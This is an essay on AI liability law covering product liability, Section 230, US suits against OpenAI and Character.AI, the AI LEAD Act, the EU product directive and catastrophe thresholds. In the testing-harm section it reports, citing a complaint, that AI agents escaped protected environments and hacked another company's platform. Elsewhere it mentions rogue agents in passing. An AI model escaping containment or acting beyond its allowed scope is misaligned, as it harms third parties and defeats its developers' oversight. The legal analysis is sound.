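A product can also be defective because its maker failed to warn about a foreseeable risk. A warning in the answer itself that stopping this drug quickly can cause fatal seizures is probably more useful than a line under the chat box saying that the system makes mistakes. The user must still show that she would have followed the better warning. Warnings are even less useful against large disasters. The drivers in the tunnel never saw the coding tool's terms of use, and a person trying to make a pathogen would ignore them.

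### Product, service or speech

These tests apply only if the court accepts that it is dealing with a product. Courts have been even more reluctant to impose strict liability for information than for software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two mushroom hunters relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, ate what they had picked and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court refused to treat the ideas in the book as a product. It distinguished aeronautical charts, which other courts had held to be products, reasoning that a chart is a technical tool, like a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product when it fails to do what its designers intended.

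The tapering schedule resembles the mushroom book, while the code that shut off the tunnel fans is much closer to the compass. The code operated the fans directly, without anyone in the tunnel reading and believing it. Product liability may therefore fit AI-written software and the actions of AI agents better than it fits AI advice, whatever the size of the loss.

The leading ruling on chatbots came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida suit over the death of Sewell Setzer, a teenager who had grown attached to a chatbot modelled on a *Game of Thrones* character. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway held that the app was a product for claims about defects in the app rather than "ideas or expressions within the app". She cited design choices such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools. She reasoned that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects",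 according to Law360's *Google, Character.AI Can't Escape Suit Over Teen's Suicide*.

Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, argues that this distinction is illusory because nobody can describe a defect in the app without describing what the app does. He would limit product liability to physical goods. His objection is strong when the alleged defect is the wording of an answer. A missing age check is easier to separate from the conversation, although Goldman argues that the government can't constitutionally require one. The tapering case would be harder to classify, because the patient would blame the developer's failure to filter medical answers, while the developer would argue that she was suing over the wording of an answer.

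Conway also let the plaintiff proceed against Google as a component maker, based on the allegation that Google had built the underlying model and helped integrate it into the app. Goldman worries that this could make any company that supplies a model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. Component makers have defences, especially when they sell a non-defective general-purpose part and take no role in designing the finished product, but the plaintiff alleged that Google had taken a substantial role. Still, the ruling gives a victim with a very large claim a way to seek damages from a company that can pay them, not just from a small deployer.

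Defendants in federal court have no automatic right to appeal this kind of ruling before trial, and the case settled in January 2026, so no appeals court will review Conway's reasoning in it. The ruling is one trial judge's view of what a complaint alleged, and other courts are free to disagree.

### Section 230 and the First Amendment

Section 230, a 1996 federal law, bars courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided, which protects websites from most suits over what their users post. A company loses that protection for content it helped create or develop, and a chatbot composes its own sentences. Developers can argue that the model only rearranges material from its training data and the user's prompt. That argument looks weak for the tapering schedule, which no third party wrote, but is stronger when an AI system quotes a dangerous web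 page word for word.

Plaintiffs can sometimes avoid Section 230 by suing over a product's design, even when third-party content is involved. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), parents claimed that a Snapchat feature displaying a user's speed had encouraged their sons to drive at more than 100 miles per hour before a fatal crash. A federal appeals court allowed the claim because it concerned Snap's own product. Character Technologies did not rely on Section 230 when it asked Conway to dismiss the *Garcia* suit.

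It relied instead on the First Amendment, arguing that users have a right to receive what a chatbot writes. Conway said she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech. Goldman thinks this is plainly wrong, because speech consists of strung-together words, and he would have asked whose speech it was. The free-speech organisation FIRE calls her analysis cursory in its case page, *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, and notes that the First Amendment has barred similar claims against other media for decades.

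Goldman and FIRE are probably right that a chatbot's conversation is some kind of speech, but that doesn't give its developer complete immunity. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three people killed by a contract killer sue the publisher of the murder manual he had followed. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it meant to help criminals. An AI developer would not concede that, so *Rice* would not decide a case about a model that explained how to culture a pathogen. Still, step-by-step technical help is harder to defend as protected expression than a gloomy conversation about philosophy. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's computers, the developer would struggle to describe the break-in as speech at all. The speech defence is likely to be strongest in suits over conversations, which so far have mostly concerned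 individual deaths and injuries.

### The suits against OpenAI

The largest group of such suits is in San Francisco. In February 2026, a judge brought together twelve California cases that accuse OpenAI of selling an unreasonably dangerous chatbot without adequate testing or warnings, and paused them until a single trial judge took over (San Francisco Superior Court, *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*, 2026). Judge Ethan Schulman now has the cases, and in August he approved the plaintiffs' lead lawyers (MLex, *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases*, 2026). The number of suits had grown to 33 by 1 December (Focal News, *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide*, 2026).

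One of the families in KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* lost a 15-year-old son, Mathias Habib. His father told KQED that the words "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" came up 32 times in three of the boy's sessions with ChatGPT. Complaints like his will test *Garcia*'s distinction between design and expression, because the conversation offered as evidence of bad design is also the expression that *Garcia* set aside.

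OpenAI also disputes causation in the suit by Adam Raine's family. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports that the company argued ChatGPT had told Raine more than 100 times to seek help and that he had shown serious risk factors for years before using it. If a jury accepts that account, the family could lose even if ChatGPT was a defective product.

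Other courts may rule first. In April 2026 a federal judge in California refused to halt *Lyons v. OpenAI*, which concerns a man who killed his mother and then himself. The judge doubted that a separate state case brought by the mother's estate would resolve everything in the federal one, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026). In Florida, OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports that the company says it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn anyone. That argument matters most for catastrophic misuse, where the victims almost always have no relationship with the developer.

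Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states followed on 14 October. Their main charge is that the company made unfounded claims about safety (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). A court can rule on a claim about misleading statements without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product or whether its answers are speech.

### The AI LEAD Act

Congress could settle the product question by statute. In September 2025 Senators Dick Durbin, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, introduced S. 2937, the *AI LEAD Act*, which would define every AI system as a product and let people sue in federal court. A developer would be liable if its system caused harm in any of four ways:

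- the developer designed the system without reasonable care;
- it failed to take reasonable care in giving instructions or warnings;
- the system did not live up to an express promise about it;
- the system was in a "defective condition unreasonably dangerous" when someone used or misused it in a foreseeable way.

Only the fourth route imposes strict liability, and it applies even if the developer "exercised all possible care". The bill doesn't define a defective condition. It requires proof of a reasonable alternative design only for the first route, so a court would have to decide whether the fourth requires it too. Strict liability adds little if that proof is required. Without that requirement, the patient in the tapering case might win by showing only that the answer was dangerously wrong. The definition of "design" includes "unexpected skills or behaviors", so a developer couldn't argue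 that it never designed the ability that caused the harm.

Jamie Lanphear, a lawyer at Reed Smith who wrote about the bill for a defence-side blog, calls another provision biased. Under it, a system that violated a relevant safety rule would automatically count as defective, while compliance would only be evidence in the developer's favour. The provision is less one-sided than it looks, because a safety rule usually sets a minimum, and a product can meet the minimum and still be dangerous. She makes a stronger objection to the rule that lets courts infer a defect when the harm is of a kind that ordinarily results from one, because nobody has much experience of what ordinarily goes wrong with a large model.

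Under the bill, anyone who uses an AI system is a deployer, even a private person at home. Deployers would be liable as developers if they substantially modified the system in a way the developer had not authorised or reasonably anticipated, or if they intentionally misused it and so caused the harm. Otherwise, a court would normally dismiss a deployer once the developer was in the case, provided the developer could pay any likely judgment. A deployer may also be liable in place of a developer that is insolvent or beyond the court's reach, but could then try to recover the money from the developer.

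This condition makes a deployer's right to dismissal depend on the size of the loss. If a hospital's chatbot injures one patient, the developer can pay and the hospital is dismissed from the case. If the same fault kills thousands of patients in hundreds of hospitals and the claims exceed the developer's assets, the hospitals lose that right, even though they have done nothing different. The sponsors may have written the condition with small or foreign developers in mind, but its effect could be greatest in a catastrophe.

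According to Durbin and Hawley's summary, *Aligning Incentives for Leadership, Excellence, and Advancement in Development (AI LEAD) Act*, the bill would also cover harm that happened before it became law. States could keep or pass stronger protections. Lanphear thought in late 2025 that the bill was unlikely to pass in its current form. It has not become law and will lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027 unless both chambers pass it first.

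The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, offers states a narrower model bill in *Against AI Personhood and Towards AI as a Product* (2026). The bill would classify only frontier models as products and treat their developers as manufacturers. It would also void contracts that shift a frontier developer's liability onto smaller businesses. Because coverage depends on the size of the model rather than the size of the harm, a person defamed or injured by a frontier model would have a clearer claim than a person with the same injury from a smaller model.

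### The new European directive

The European Union's Directive 2024/2853 treats software as a product, including AI systems that run in the cloud and programs on a device. It replaces a law from 1985 and applies to products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A model released before that date stays under the old rules, but a substantial modification, including one made through an update, can bring it under the new ones.

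European law still distinguishes a product from the information it carries. In the *Krone* case (2021), an Austrian newspaper advised readers to leave grated horseradish on aching joints for two to five hours, when the writer had meant minutes. A reader followed the advice and suffered a toxic skin reaction. The EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product, and the new directive's preamble repeats that information is not a product. An AI developer will surely compare the tapering schedule to the horseradish column. The patient can reply that the newspaper only printed advice a person had written, while the tapering schedule was generated by the product, the AI system. That seems the better reading, but the court has not yet decided the question.

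A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Judges must consider, among other things, foreseeable use, cybersecurity and any ability to keep learning after release. The severity of possible harm also matters. In a 2015 case about pacemakers with an unusually high risk of failure, the Court of Justice held that patients could expect especially high safety from a device their lives depended on. It allowed courts to treat every pacemaker in the affected group as defective without proof that a particular one had failed. Millions of people may use identical copies of one AI model, so proof of a defect in one case could help many other claimants.

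The directive's rules on evidence may matter even more, because many European courts give plaintiffs little access to a company's files. The patient would first present enough evidence to make her claim plausible, such as the chat log and her hospital records. The court could then order the developer to disclose relevant evidence, with protection for trade secrets. The court would presume the system was defective if the developer refused, if the system did not meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm, or if it obviously malfunctioned in ordinary use.

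Courts also presume causation when a product is defective and the damage is typical of that defect. If technical complexity still makes proof excessively difficult, the patient need only show that the product was likely defective or that the defect likely caused her injury. The developer can rebut any of these presumptions. In the *Lyons* and *Raine* suits, by contrast, the families must prove both defect and causation in the ordinary way.

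Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, victims can recover for death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data that they don't use professionally. The directive does not cover free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity, but a company that builds such software into a commercial product is liable for harm caused by its defects. The directive also excludes nuclear damage already governed by international treaties. A developer can escape liability by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific and technical knowledge of the time, unless national law removes that defence. The defence would help developers most after a disaster caused by an ability that no one had seen in a model before.

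The 1985 European directive let each country limit a producer's total liability for deaths and injuries from identical items with the same defect, as long as the limit was at least 70 million ecus, the forerunner of the euro. Germany set a limit of €85 million, and Spain and Portugal also set limits. If a single defective model had killed 1,000 people in Germany, its developer would have owed at most €85,000 per death on average under that law. The new directive, which clearly covers software, drops the option and forbids national laws that limit what a company owes under it.

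Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025 that would replace its product liability statute and remove the limit. A person can't normally rely on a directive in a suit against a private company, so in a country that missed the deadline, the old statute would still govern a patient's suit wherever judges could not interpret it to match the new rules.

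The European Commission proposed a companion law, the AI Liability Directive, in 2022. It would have helped people bring fault-based claims under national law by giving them access to evidence about high-risk AI systems and letting courts presume, in some cases, that a defendant's fault had caused the AI's harmful output. Businesses and victims of discrimination, who cannot claim under the product directive, could have used it. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and did so later that year. Some governments and companies had argued that the new product directive and the EU's AI Act made it unnecessary. Axel Voss, who led work on the proposal in the European Parliament, called the withdrawal a mistake that would leave companies facing different rules in each country. His criticism had merit, because the product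 directive leaves whole classes of loss to national fault law.

### Catastrophic losses outside product liability

Suppose defective AI software damages a European country's electricity grid. Forty people die, with damages of €2 million for each death. A million households each lose €100 worth of food. The grid company loses €2 billion of equipment, and other businesses lose €10 billion in sales. Under the new directive, the families and households could recover €180 million, about 1.5 percent of the total loss. The grid company and the other businesses could recover nothing under the directive, because it compensates only people and excludes property used exclusively for professional purposes.

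American product liability would usually cover the damaged equipment, but not if it and the software were parts of the same product. The economic loss rule would still apply to the lost sales. The AI LEAD Act, a bill, would let government lawyers, individuals and classes of individuals sue. It doesn't mention companies in that list, although it counts "financial or reputational injury" as harm, which suggests that the businesses could sue.

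| Loss | Ordinary US product liability | AI LEAD Act | New EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death or physical injury | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Damage to business equipment | Covered, except the defective product itself | Covered, but a company's right to sue is unclear | Excluded if the equipment has only professional uses |
| Lost sales without injury or damage | Usually excluded | Covered, but a company's right to sue is unclear | Excluded |
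| Harm during testing, before any release | Generally excluded | Unclear | Generally excluded |

In Europe, the families of those killed in the tunnel fire could treat the ventilation software as a product and the contractor as its manufacturer. To recover damages from the AI developer, which has far more money, they would probably have to show that the coding model itself was defective. One wrong assumption about a dead sensor, in code that an engineer then reviewed, may not be enough to prove that. Product liability would cover the deaths in principle, but the only clearly liable company might be bankrupt.

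Product liability law fits harm during internal testing worst of all. American product liability applies to businesses that sell or distribute products, and the European directive applies to products that have reached the market or entered service. The AI LEAD Act covers developers that build a system for their own use, but its design test applies at "the time of sale or distribution", and a model in testing hasn't yet been sold or distributed. A victim would have to rely on negligence, or on the rules for abnormally dangerous activities if a court were willing to extend them.

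That gap is no longer hypothetical. In July 2026, hundreds of AI agents escaped from protected environments inside OpenAI and hacked another company's online platform, according to Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026). The fund and three other advocacy groups filed that complaint in November against OpenAI and several of its competitors, seeking a court order to change how the companies behave. Private plaintiffs can't collect damages under California's unfair competition law, so even a complete victory would not compensate anyone the agents had harmed. Iowa's suit against OpenAI includes a separate count over the company's testing of autonomous agents, as Bernard and Hendrix note.

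## The case for one set of rules for harms of every size

People who want one set of liability rules object to changing the legal standard according to the number of deaths or the dollar value of the damage. They think a company whose chatbot injures a thousand patients should be held to the same standard as if it had injured one. Negligence, product liability and the rules on dangerous activities would all remain, each for its own kind of case. Few defenders of existing law have written directly about setting a separate standard for larger harms. Most of them oppose special rules for AI in general, and part of the case against special rules for catastrophes has to be inferred from that.

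### Existing law over new law

Gregory Dickinson, a law professor at the University of Nebraska, makes the most sweeping defence of existing law in *Law Proofing the Future* (2026). He describes a cycle in which people marvel at a new technology, then fear it, then legislate, with examples from Gutenberg's press to elevators and ChatGPT. He argues that the resulting statutes tend to protect established companies and that agencies then struggle to update them. In his view, the general rules on compensation, contract and crime already cover inventions that nobody had imagined when judges developed those rules. He concludes that legal change in response to technology should be "rare, modest, and general". A separate liability rule for AI disasters that kill a hundred people would not be general.

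The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an expert group that issues statements on how English law applies to new technology, takes a similar view. It thinks existing doctrines should be enough to decide who is liable for harm caused by AI. According to the law firm A&O Shearman, the group expects courts to extend those doctrines step by step, by analogy with earlier cases.

The Trump administration took the same position in September 2026, after Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for AI companies to slow down and asked for an antitrust exemption so that they could discuss safety with each other. David Sacks, formerly the White House's AI czar and now co-chair of the president's council of science advisers, replied that making your own product safe is a basic duty. He said companies should not ask for antitrust or liability exemptions in exchange, according to 凤凰网's *白宫科技顾问抨击美AI巨头* (2026),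 a Chinese account of a Bloomberg interview. *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Sacks wants product liability to discipline the industry instead of a system of government approvals.

The next day, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told a House committee that the best guarantee of safety is that "the creators are liable for what they build and generate". Wright (2026) reports in *Don't Give AI Companies What They Want, U.S. Treasury Secretary Tells Lawmakers* that he also warned against any kind of liability exemption. A week later, Pringle (2026) quoted him in *If AI is going to destroy humanity* as telling the companies, "We cannot absolve you of responsibility."

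Bessent and Sacks were arguing about exemptions and regulation, and neither offered a theory of how the severity of a harm should affect liability. But their position rules out both a liability shield for catastrophes, which would be an exemption, and a stricter standard for catastrophes, which would be a new rule. Sacks is more flexible about regulation than about liability. He called transparency and audit standards a good idea, provided the auditors are truly independent of the AI companies.

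Liability and regulation can treat severity differently. In *Liability, regulation, and AI's new false dichotomy*, Marcus (2026) agrees that AI companies should pay for the damage they cause but objects to using liability as an argument against regulation. He is right that supporting liability doesn't require opposing regulation. A state could keep the same tort rules for every harm and still require special audits of models that might help someone build a weapon.

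Existing law may not cover some harms at all, which is a harder problem for the administration. Eastland (2026), in *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue*, found few precedents on who pays when an agent goes rogue, or on how careful its developer must be. The main federal hacking statute requires intent, which is hard to prove when an agent acts on its own. Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, reports a warning from Gabriel Weil, who favours strict liability, that agents could do things that would be crimes if a person did them, "and yet no one could be liable under current law".

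At a Senate hearing on 30 September, Senator Josh Hawley called for new liability rules, which puts him at odds with much of his party and the White House, according to Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for 'rogue' AI agents* (2026). A bill he has proposed with Senator Chris Murphy would make developers liable if they did not reasonably restrict their models' ability to hack. A draft from Representative Lori Trahan would cover even careful developers. As Stanciuc describes them, both proposals base liability on what the developer or its model did and set no minimum number of victims. That seems the right way to fill this gap, because a clinic needs a remedy when an agent wrecks its computers, however many other clinics the agent attacked.

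### Damages that grow with the harm

Ordinary damages rise with each additional victim, and negligence law requires more care when the possible harm is larger, so legislatures don't have to define which harms are catastrophic. A special rule for catastrophes would have to correct some failure in this system, and the failure usually cited is that a company can't pay more than it has.

Some defendants can't pay for all the harm they cause, but a death toll is a poor way to identify them, because ability to pay depends on the size of the loss relative to the defendant's wealth. At $10 million per death, a developer worth $500 billion could pay for 50,000 deaths, while a contractor worth $5 million couldn't pay for one. A statute that changed the rules at 100 deaths would affect the developer at 1/500 of the deaths it could pay for, and the contractor only after its money had run out. A legislature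 worried about unpaid claims could instead require companies to carry insurance that matches the risks they create, without changing the rules on who is liable.

Insurance is not enough when a loss exceeds what any group of insurers could cover, as the loss would if a pathogen killed a million people.

### What courts learn from frequent cases

Kenneth Abraham of the University of Virginia and Catherine Sharkey of New York University think that ordinary tort law can handle many AI harms with little or no adjustment. Their paper, *Untangling AI Liability* (2026), argues that the opacity of AI systems is less of an obstacle than many scholars suppose. A court can decide whether a company behaved reasonably, whether its design was defective or whether a statement was defamatory without reconstructing what happened inside a model. They discussed the role of tort law in November on the Technology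 Policy Institute podcast *Courts Can Address AI Harms Before Regulators Do* (2026). Courts can act sooner because they need only someone with a claim, while a regulator needs a statute, a budget and a finished rule.

Judges have adapted the law to new machines before. In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only the business that had sold it to them. That changed with *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), when New York's highest court let a car owner sue the manufacturer over a collapsed wheel even though he had bought the car from a dealer. Judge Benjamin Cardozo reasoned from earlier suits over a mislabelled poison, a painter's scaffold and an exploding coffee urn. The legal publication Lawfare treats the case as the start of a long, flexible response to new technologies, and argues that AI fits the same pattern.

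American judges seem to be taking the same approach to AI. Insurance Business' *Who is liable when AI goes rogue?* reports that researchers examined 559 federal court opinions in which AI played a role in the parties' arguments and found that courts had mainly relied on existing doctrines. The study is good evidence of what judges do, but it can't establish that the old doctrines produced good results. It also covers only federal courts, while state courts make most tort law.

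Frequent cases also show insurers what claims cost and show companies which precautions juries expect. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, adds that regulators can learn from them too. Her model is American medicine, where companies face both federal approval and lawsuits, and regulators and courts can learn from each other.

None of this learning works well for a disaster that happens once. If a filter cuts a chatbot's dangerous medical answers from 100 a year to 50, the developer can see the improvement in a single year's records. But suppose ten developers each face a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of causing a catastrophe. Over fifty years, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 5 percent, or about 2.5 percent if every developer adopted a safeguard that halved the risk. Fifty years without a catastrophe would therefore give a court almost no evidence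 of whether the safeguard worked.

Courts can act before a regulator does, but usually only after someone has been harmed. If a chatbot gives bad advice about epilepsy drugs, the first family's suit may protect thousands of later patients, whereas a suit over an engineered pandemic would come after most of the harm. Even routine cases can be slow to establish how careful companies must be. Character Technologies, for example, settled *Garcia* before any jury had considered that question for a chatbot company.

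Abraham and Sharkey's position also only partly supports complete uniformity. They say that tort law has moved over centuries from many special rules towards a nearly uniform standard of care, and they would partly reverse that movement for AI. They think it would usually be unworkable to treat all AI as a product, treat it all as a service, or give it all immunity. They would apply negligence, product liability, strict liability or a scheme designed by a legislature, depending on the application and the type of harm. This approach does not require a threshold based on the number of deaths, but it would allow a separate rule for, say, models that can design pathogens.

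### Guessing at rare disasters

A legislature that writes a rule for an unprecedented disaster has to guess how likely the disaster is. If the possible loss is $200 billion, a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 means an expected loss of $200 million a year, while a chance of 1 in a million means $200,000. A levy based on the first estimate would be a thousand times too high if the second were correct.

Dickinson considers this a general weakness of lawmaking about technology. He draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek, who argued that no central authority can gather the scattered, changing information it would need to plan well. Dickinson also expects the largest technology companies to shape the rules, because they have the most to gain and are the best organised. In CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, Sacks said of fears about AI, "I think this is becoming a panic."

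Dickinson's history is weaker evidence than he suggests. Many of the technologies on his list had critics who now look foolish, but someone who picked asbestos, thalidomide and leaded petrol could argue just as easily that lawmakers react too late. Unreliable estimates can be too low as well as too high.

Negligence law also depends on the kind of estimate that Dickinson doesn't trust legislators to make, because a jury has to weigh the cost of a safeguard against the chance of disaster. Under strict liability, the jury doesn't need that estimate. The developer has to make it beforehand, with better information than anyone else has. Distrust of forecasts is therefore a good reason to oppose a levy or a shield that depends on a forecast, but it gives little reason to prefer negligence to strict liability.

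In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Donald Hawthorne, a lawyer at Carter Ledyard, asks whether negligence is an adequate framework for AI agents if reasonable care in using them can't eliminate the danger to other people. That question arises for small losses as well as large ones. If a carefully run agent still occasionally deletes a stranger's files, negligence law leaves the stranger with the loss.

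### The burden on ordinary use

Rules written for disasters can make ordinary services more expensive. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, explains how strict liability for AI companies could hurt the people it is meant to protect. Many people already have insurance that covers some of the cost of an injury. If the companies must insure against the same injuries, customers may pay for overlapping cover through higher prices.

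For example, suppose strict liability prevents $1 of injuries per user each year and lets health insurers cut their premiums by 50 cents, but the AI company raises its price by $2.50 to cover liability insurance and legal costs. Each user is $1 worse off, even though the service is safer. If the rule prevented $3 of injuries instead, each user would be $1 better off, so Geistfeld's argument depends on how much the stricter rule reduces injuries.

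Geistfeld's argument also applies best to strict liability for every AI injury. A rule confined to catastrophes would duplicate much less everyday insurance cover, so the argument could even favour treating catastrophes separately. More generally, Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that concerns about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that cyber insurance also began as a tiny business and is now worth $16.6 billion in the United States alone.

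Disasters can also draw public debate away from common injuries. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)*, a post in the newsletter Hyperdimensional, considers how far tort law should govern AI at all. In the comments, its author complained that safety advocates "myopically obsess about third party harm" and neglect nearly everything else, including what contracts could do. The author accepts that catastrophic harms are different, so the complaint is more about the balance of attention than about any particular rule.

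State laws give some support to the complaint that attention to catastrophe comes at the expense of routine harms. California, New York and Illinois have all defined AI catastrophe in detail, and none of their catastrophe statutes gives an injured person a new claim for damages. But lawmakers can address both. In the same year that California passed its catastrophe law, it also barred defendants from escaping liability by blaming an autonomous AI, which helps victims of small harms as much as victims of large ones.

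### When nobody can separate the person from the machine

Before a court can decide who pays, it may have to work out whether a person or an AI system made the mistake. Mukherjee and Chang (2025), in *Stochastic, Dynamic, Fluid Autonomy in Agentic AI*, argue that this is often impossible. An agent may take different steps each time it receives the same request. It also adapts to its user's feedback, and the user gradually adapts to it. They imagine a legal scholar who has often asked for comparisons with foreign constitutions, and whose agent then adds foreign cases without being asked. The idea came partly from her old requests and partly from the system, and there may be no way to separate the two contributions.

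Mukherjee and Chang call this "unmappability", and they think any rule that depends on who contributed what fails when the contributions have fused. A rule that ignores contributions works in those cases, but it treats a person who did nearly everything like a person who did very little. A legislature could write one rule for separable work and another for inseparable work, but courts would then have to decide which work is separable, which is just as uncertain. They conclude that the law may need to treat human and machine contributions as functionally equivalent. They call this rule a "pragmatic necessity" and don't claim that people and machines are morally equal.

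They apply the idea to copyright and patents as well as liability. In liability cases, they say, the law has relied on the user's control over the output and the developer's ability to foresee how people will use the system. An agent can weaken both. Suppose an agent built to draft contracts gradually takes on financial forecasting and makes a costly error. The developer says it never intended that use, and the user says the agent seemed capable of it. Either nobody pays, or the blame falls on the person closest to the error, who may have had little real control.

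The 2025 paper contains no rule for catastrophes or mass casualties. Its closest proposals are these:

- strict liability for developers of highly autonomous agents in "critical domains", or of systems that laws such as the EU's AI Act class as "high-risk";
- broader liability for organisations that deploy agents, perhaps reduced if they follow best practices;
- no-fault compensation funds for particular sectors, similar to the American programme for vaccine injuries and possibly paid for by a levy on AI deployment.

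Users would remain liable in negligence for foreseeable misuse. Risk categories based on where an agent works are an imperfect guide to how much harm it can do. For example, the AI Act treats software that screens job applicants as high-risk, though a bad hiring tool is unlikely to kill a hundred people.

The published version of the argument, *Fluid Agency in AI Systems* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026), comes closer to dividing harms by severity. It suggests strict liability in "high-impact or safety-critical domains" and no-fault compensation for "widespread, lower-level harms". So functional equivalence can't be cited as an argument for one liability rule for every harm. It does support the narrower point that problems of attribution don't depend on the size of the harm. If nobody can tell whether the tunnel software's fatal assumption came from the contractor's instructions or from the model,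 that remains true whether the fire kills one person or a hundred.

After a large enough loss, it may be worth paying to trace who contributed what. Nobody would spend $50,000 on experts to trace the origin of a wrong airfare, but after a disaster that cost $1 billion, investigators could examine every prompt, edit and model version. Mukherjee and Chang would answer that such records track inputs and outputs, not how the system adapted internally. That is a fair objection, but inseparable contributions are a bigger problem for deciding who wrote something than for deciding who should have prevented an accident. A court doesn't always need to know who originated an idea. It can ask whether the developer tested the model properly and whether the engineer checked the code, and if both were careless, it can hold both liable for the same deaths.

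### Ninety-nine deaths or a hundred

A threshold creates difficulties even for people who think catastrophes deserve special treatment. For example, two simplified bills might both keep ordinary negligence for incidents with fewer than 100 deaths and change the rule at 100. Under the strict-liability bill, a developer pays for all the deaths once the toll reaches 100, even if it took reasonable care. Under the shield bill, a developer pays for none of the deaths once the toll reaches 100, provided it published a safety plan and wasn't reckless. (Real proposals include the ARCH Act, which would make liability stricter, and Illinois's SB 3444, which would limit it.)

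The table assumes damages of $10 million per death. The careless developer has published a safety plan and is negligent but not reckless.

| Rule and developer | 99 deaths | 100 deaths | Effect of the hundredth death |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary negligence, careful | $0 | $0 | None |
| Ordinary negligence, careless | $990 million | $1 billion | Adds $10 million |
| Strict-liability bill, careful | $0 | $1 billion | Adds $1 billion |
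| Strict-liability bill, careless | $990 million | $1 billion | Adds $10 million |
| Shield bill, careful | $0 | $0 | None |
| Shield bill, careless | $990 million | $0 | Saves $990 million |

Under ordinary negligence, the hundredth victim's family has the same kind of claim as the first. Under the strict-liability bill, the hundredth death makes a careful developer liable for all hundred. Under the shield bill, a careless developer would be almost $1 billion better off if one more person died.

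Suppose the tunnel fire kills 99 people, and a man rescued from it dies of pneumonia five months later. Doctors disagree about whether the smoke caused his death. Under ordinary negligence, the dispute is worth $10 million and matters mainly to his family. Under the strict-liability bill, the other 99 families may recover nothing unless his death counts as the hundredth. Under the shield bill, the developer would have a strong incentive to hire experts to prove that its model caused his death.

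### Whether 120 separate deaths make one catastrophe

Now suppose that 120 people in 120 homes die over a year after following bad medical answers from the same model. Under ordinary negligence, they have 120 claims worth $1.2 billion in total, and nobody has to decide whether the deaths add up to a catastrophe. Under the two bills, that decision is worth $1.2 billion:

| | One incident | 120 incidents |
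|---|---|---|
| Strict-liability bill, careful developer | Owes $1.2 billion | Owes nothing |
| Shield bill, careless developer | Owes nothing | Owes $1.2 billion |

Whether the 120 deaths count as one incident should probably depend on what they have in common. If everyone followed the same wrong dosage, which the developer introduced in an update in March, the case resembles a contaminated batch of medicine, and a court could reasonably call it one incident. If the answers concerned forty different drugs and went wrong in different ways, the only common cause is that the model sometimes makes mistakes. Treating those deaths as a single catastrophe would be like treating a year of unrelated crashes in a popular car as one.

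Insurance lawyers know this problem well, because many policies limit what the insurer pays for each "occurrence". After the September 11 attacks, the World Trade Center's leaseholder and his insurers fought over whether two planes hitting two towers made one occurrence or two, with about $3.5 billion at stake. In 2004 one jury found a single occurrence for most of the insurers in its trial, and a second jury found two for another group, largely because the insurers had agreed to different wording. Counting occurrences will be harder still when the harm involves 120 homes over a year.

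A statute could help by defining an incident as all the deaths from one defect within twelve months, but it would still have to deal with families who sue early. Suppose the first patient dies in January and the hundredth in October. In June the first family loses its case under the strict-liability bill because the developer was careful. In October the same death becomes part of a catastrophe, for which the developer must pay even though it was careful. Either the court reopens the first case or that family gets nothing while later families are compensated. Under the shield bill, the first family might win in June and then face a demand to return the money.

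### A sliding scale instead of a threshold

A legislature could avoid the jump at 100 deaths by phasing in the stricter rule. For example, a careful developer might pay nothing for up to 50 deaths and the full amount for 150 or more, with its share rising by one percentage point for each death in between. It would owe 49 percent of $990 million, or about $485 million, for 99 deaths, and half of $1 billion, or $500 million, for 100. The hundredth death would add about $15 million instead of $1 billion, so the stakes in the dispute over the man with pneumonia would be close to their ordinary size.

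A liability shield is harder to phase in. If the share of damages a careless developer had to pay fell steadily from 100 percent at 50 deaths to zero at 150, its bill would peak at about $563 million for 75 deaths, and each further death up to 150 would reduce it. A cap on total damages would avoid this problem, because the bill would stop growing at the cap but never fall.

Neither version settles whether the 120 medical deaths count as one incident or 120. The careful developer would pay 70 percent of $1.2 billion, or $840 million, if they count as one incident, but nothing if they count as 120.

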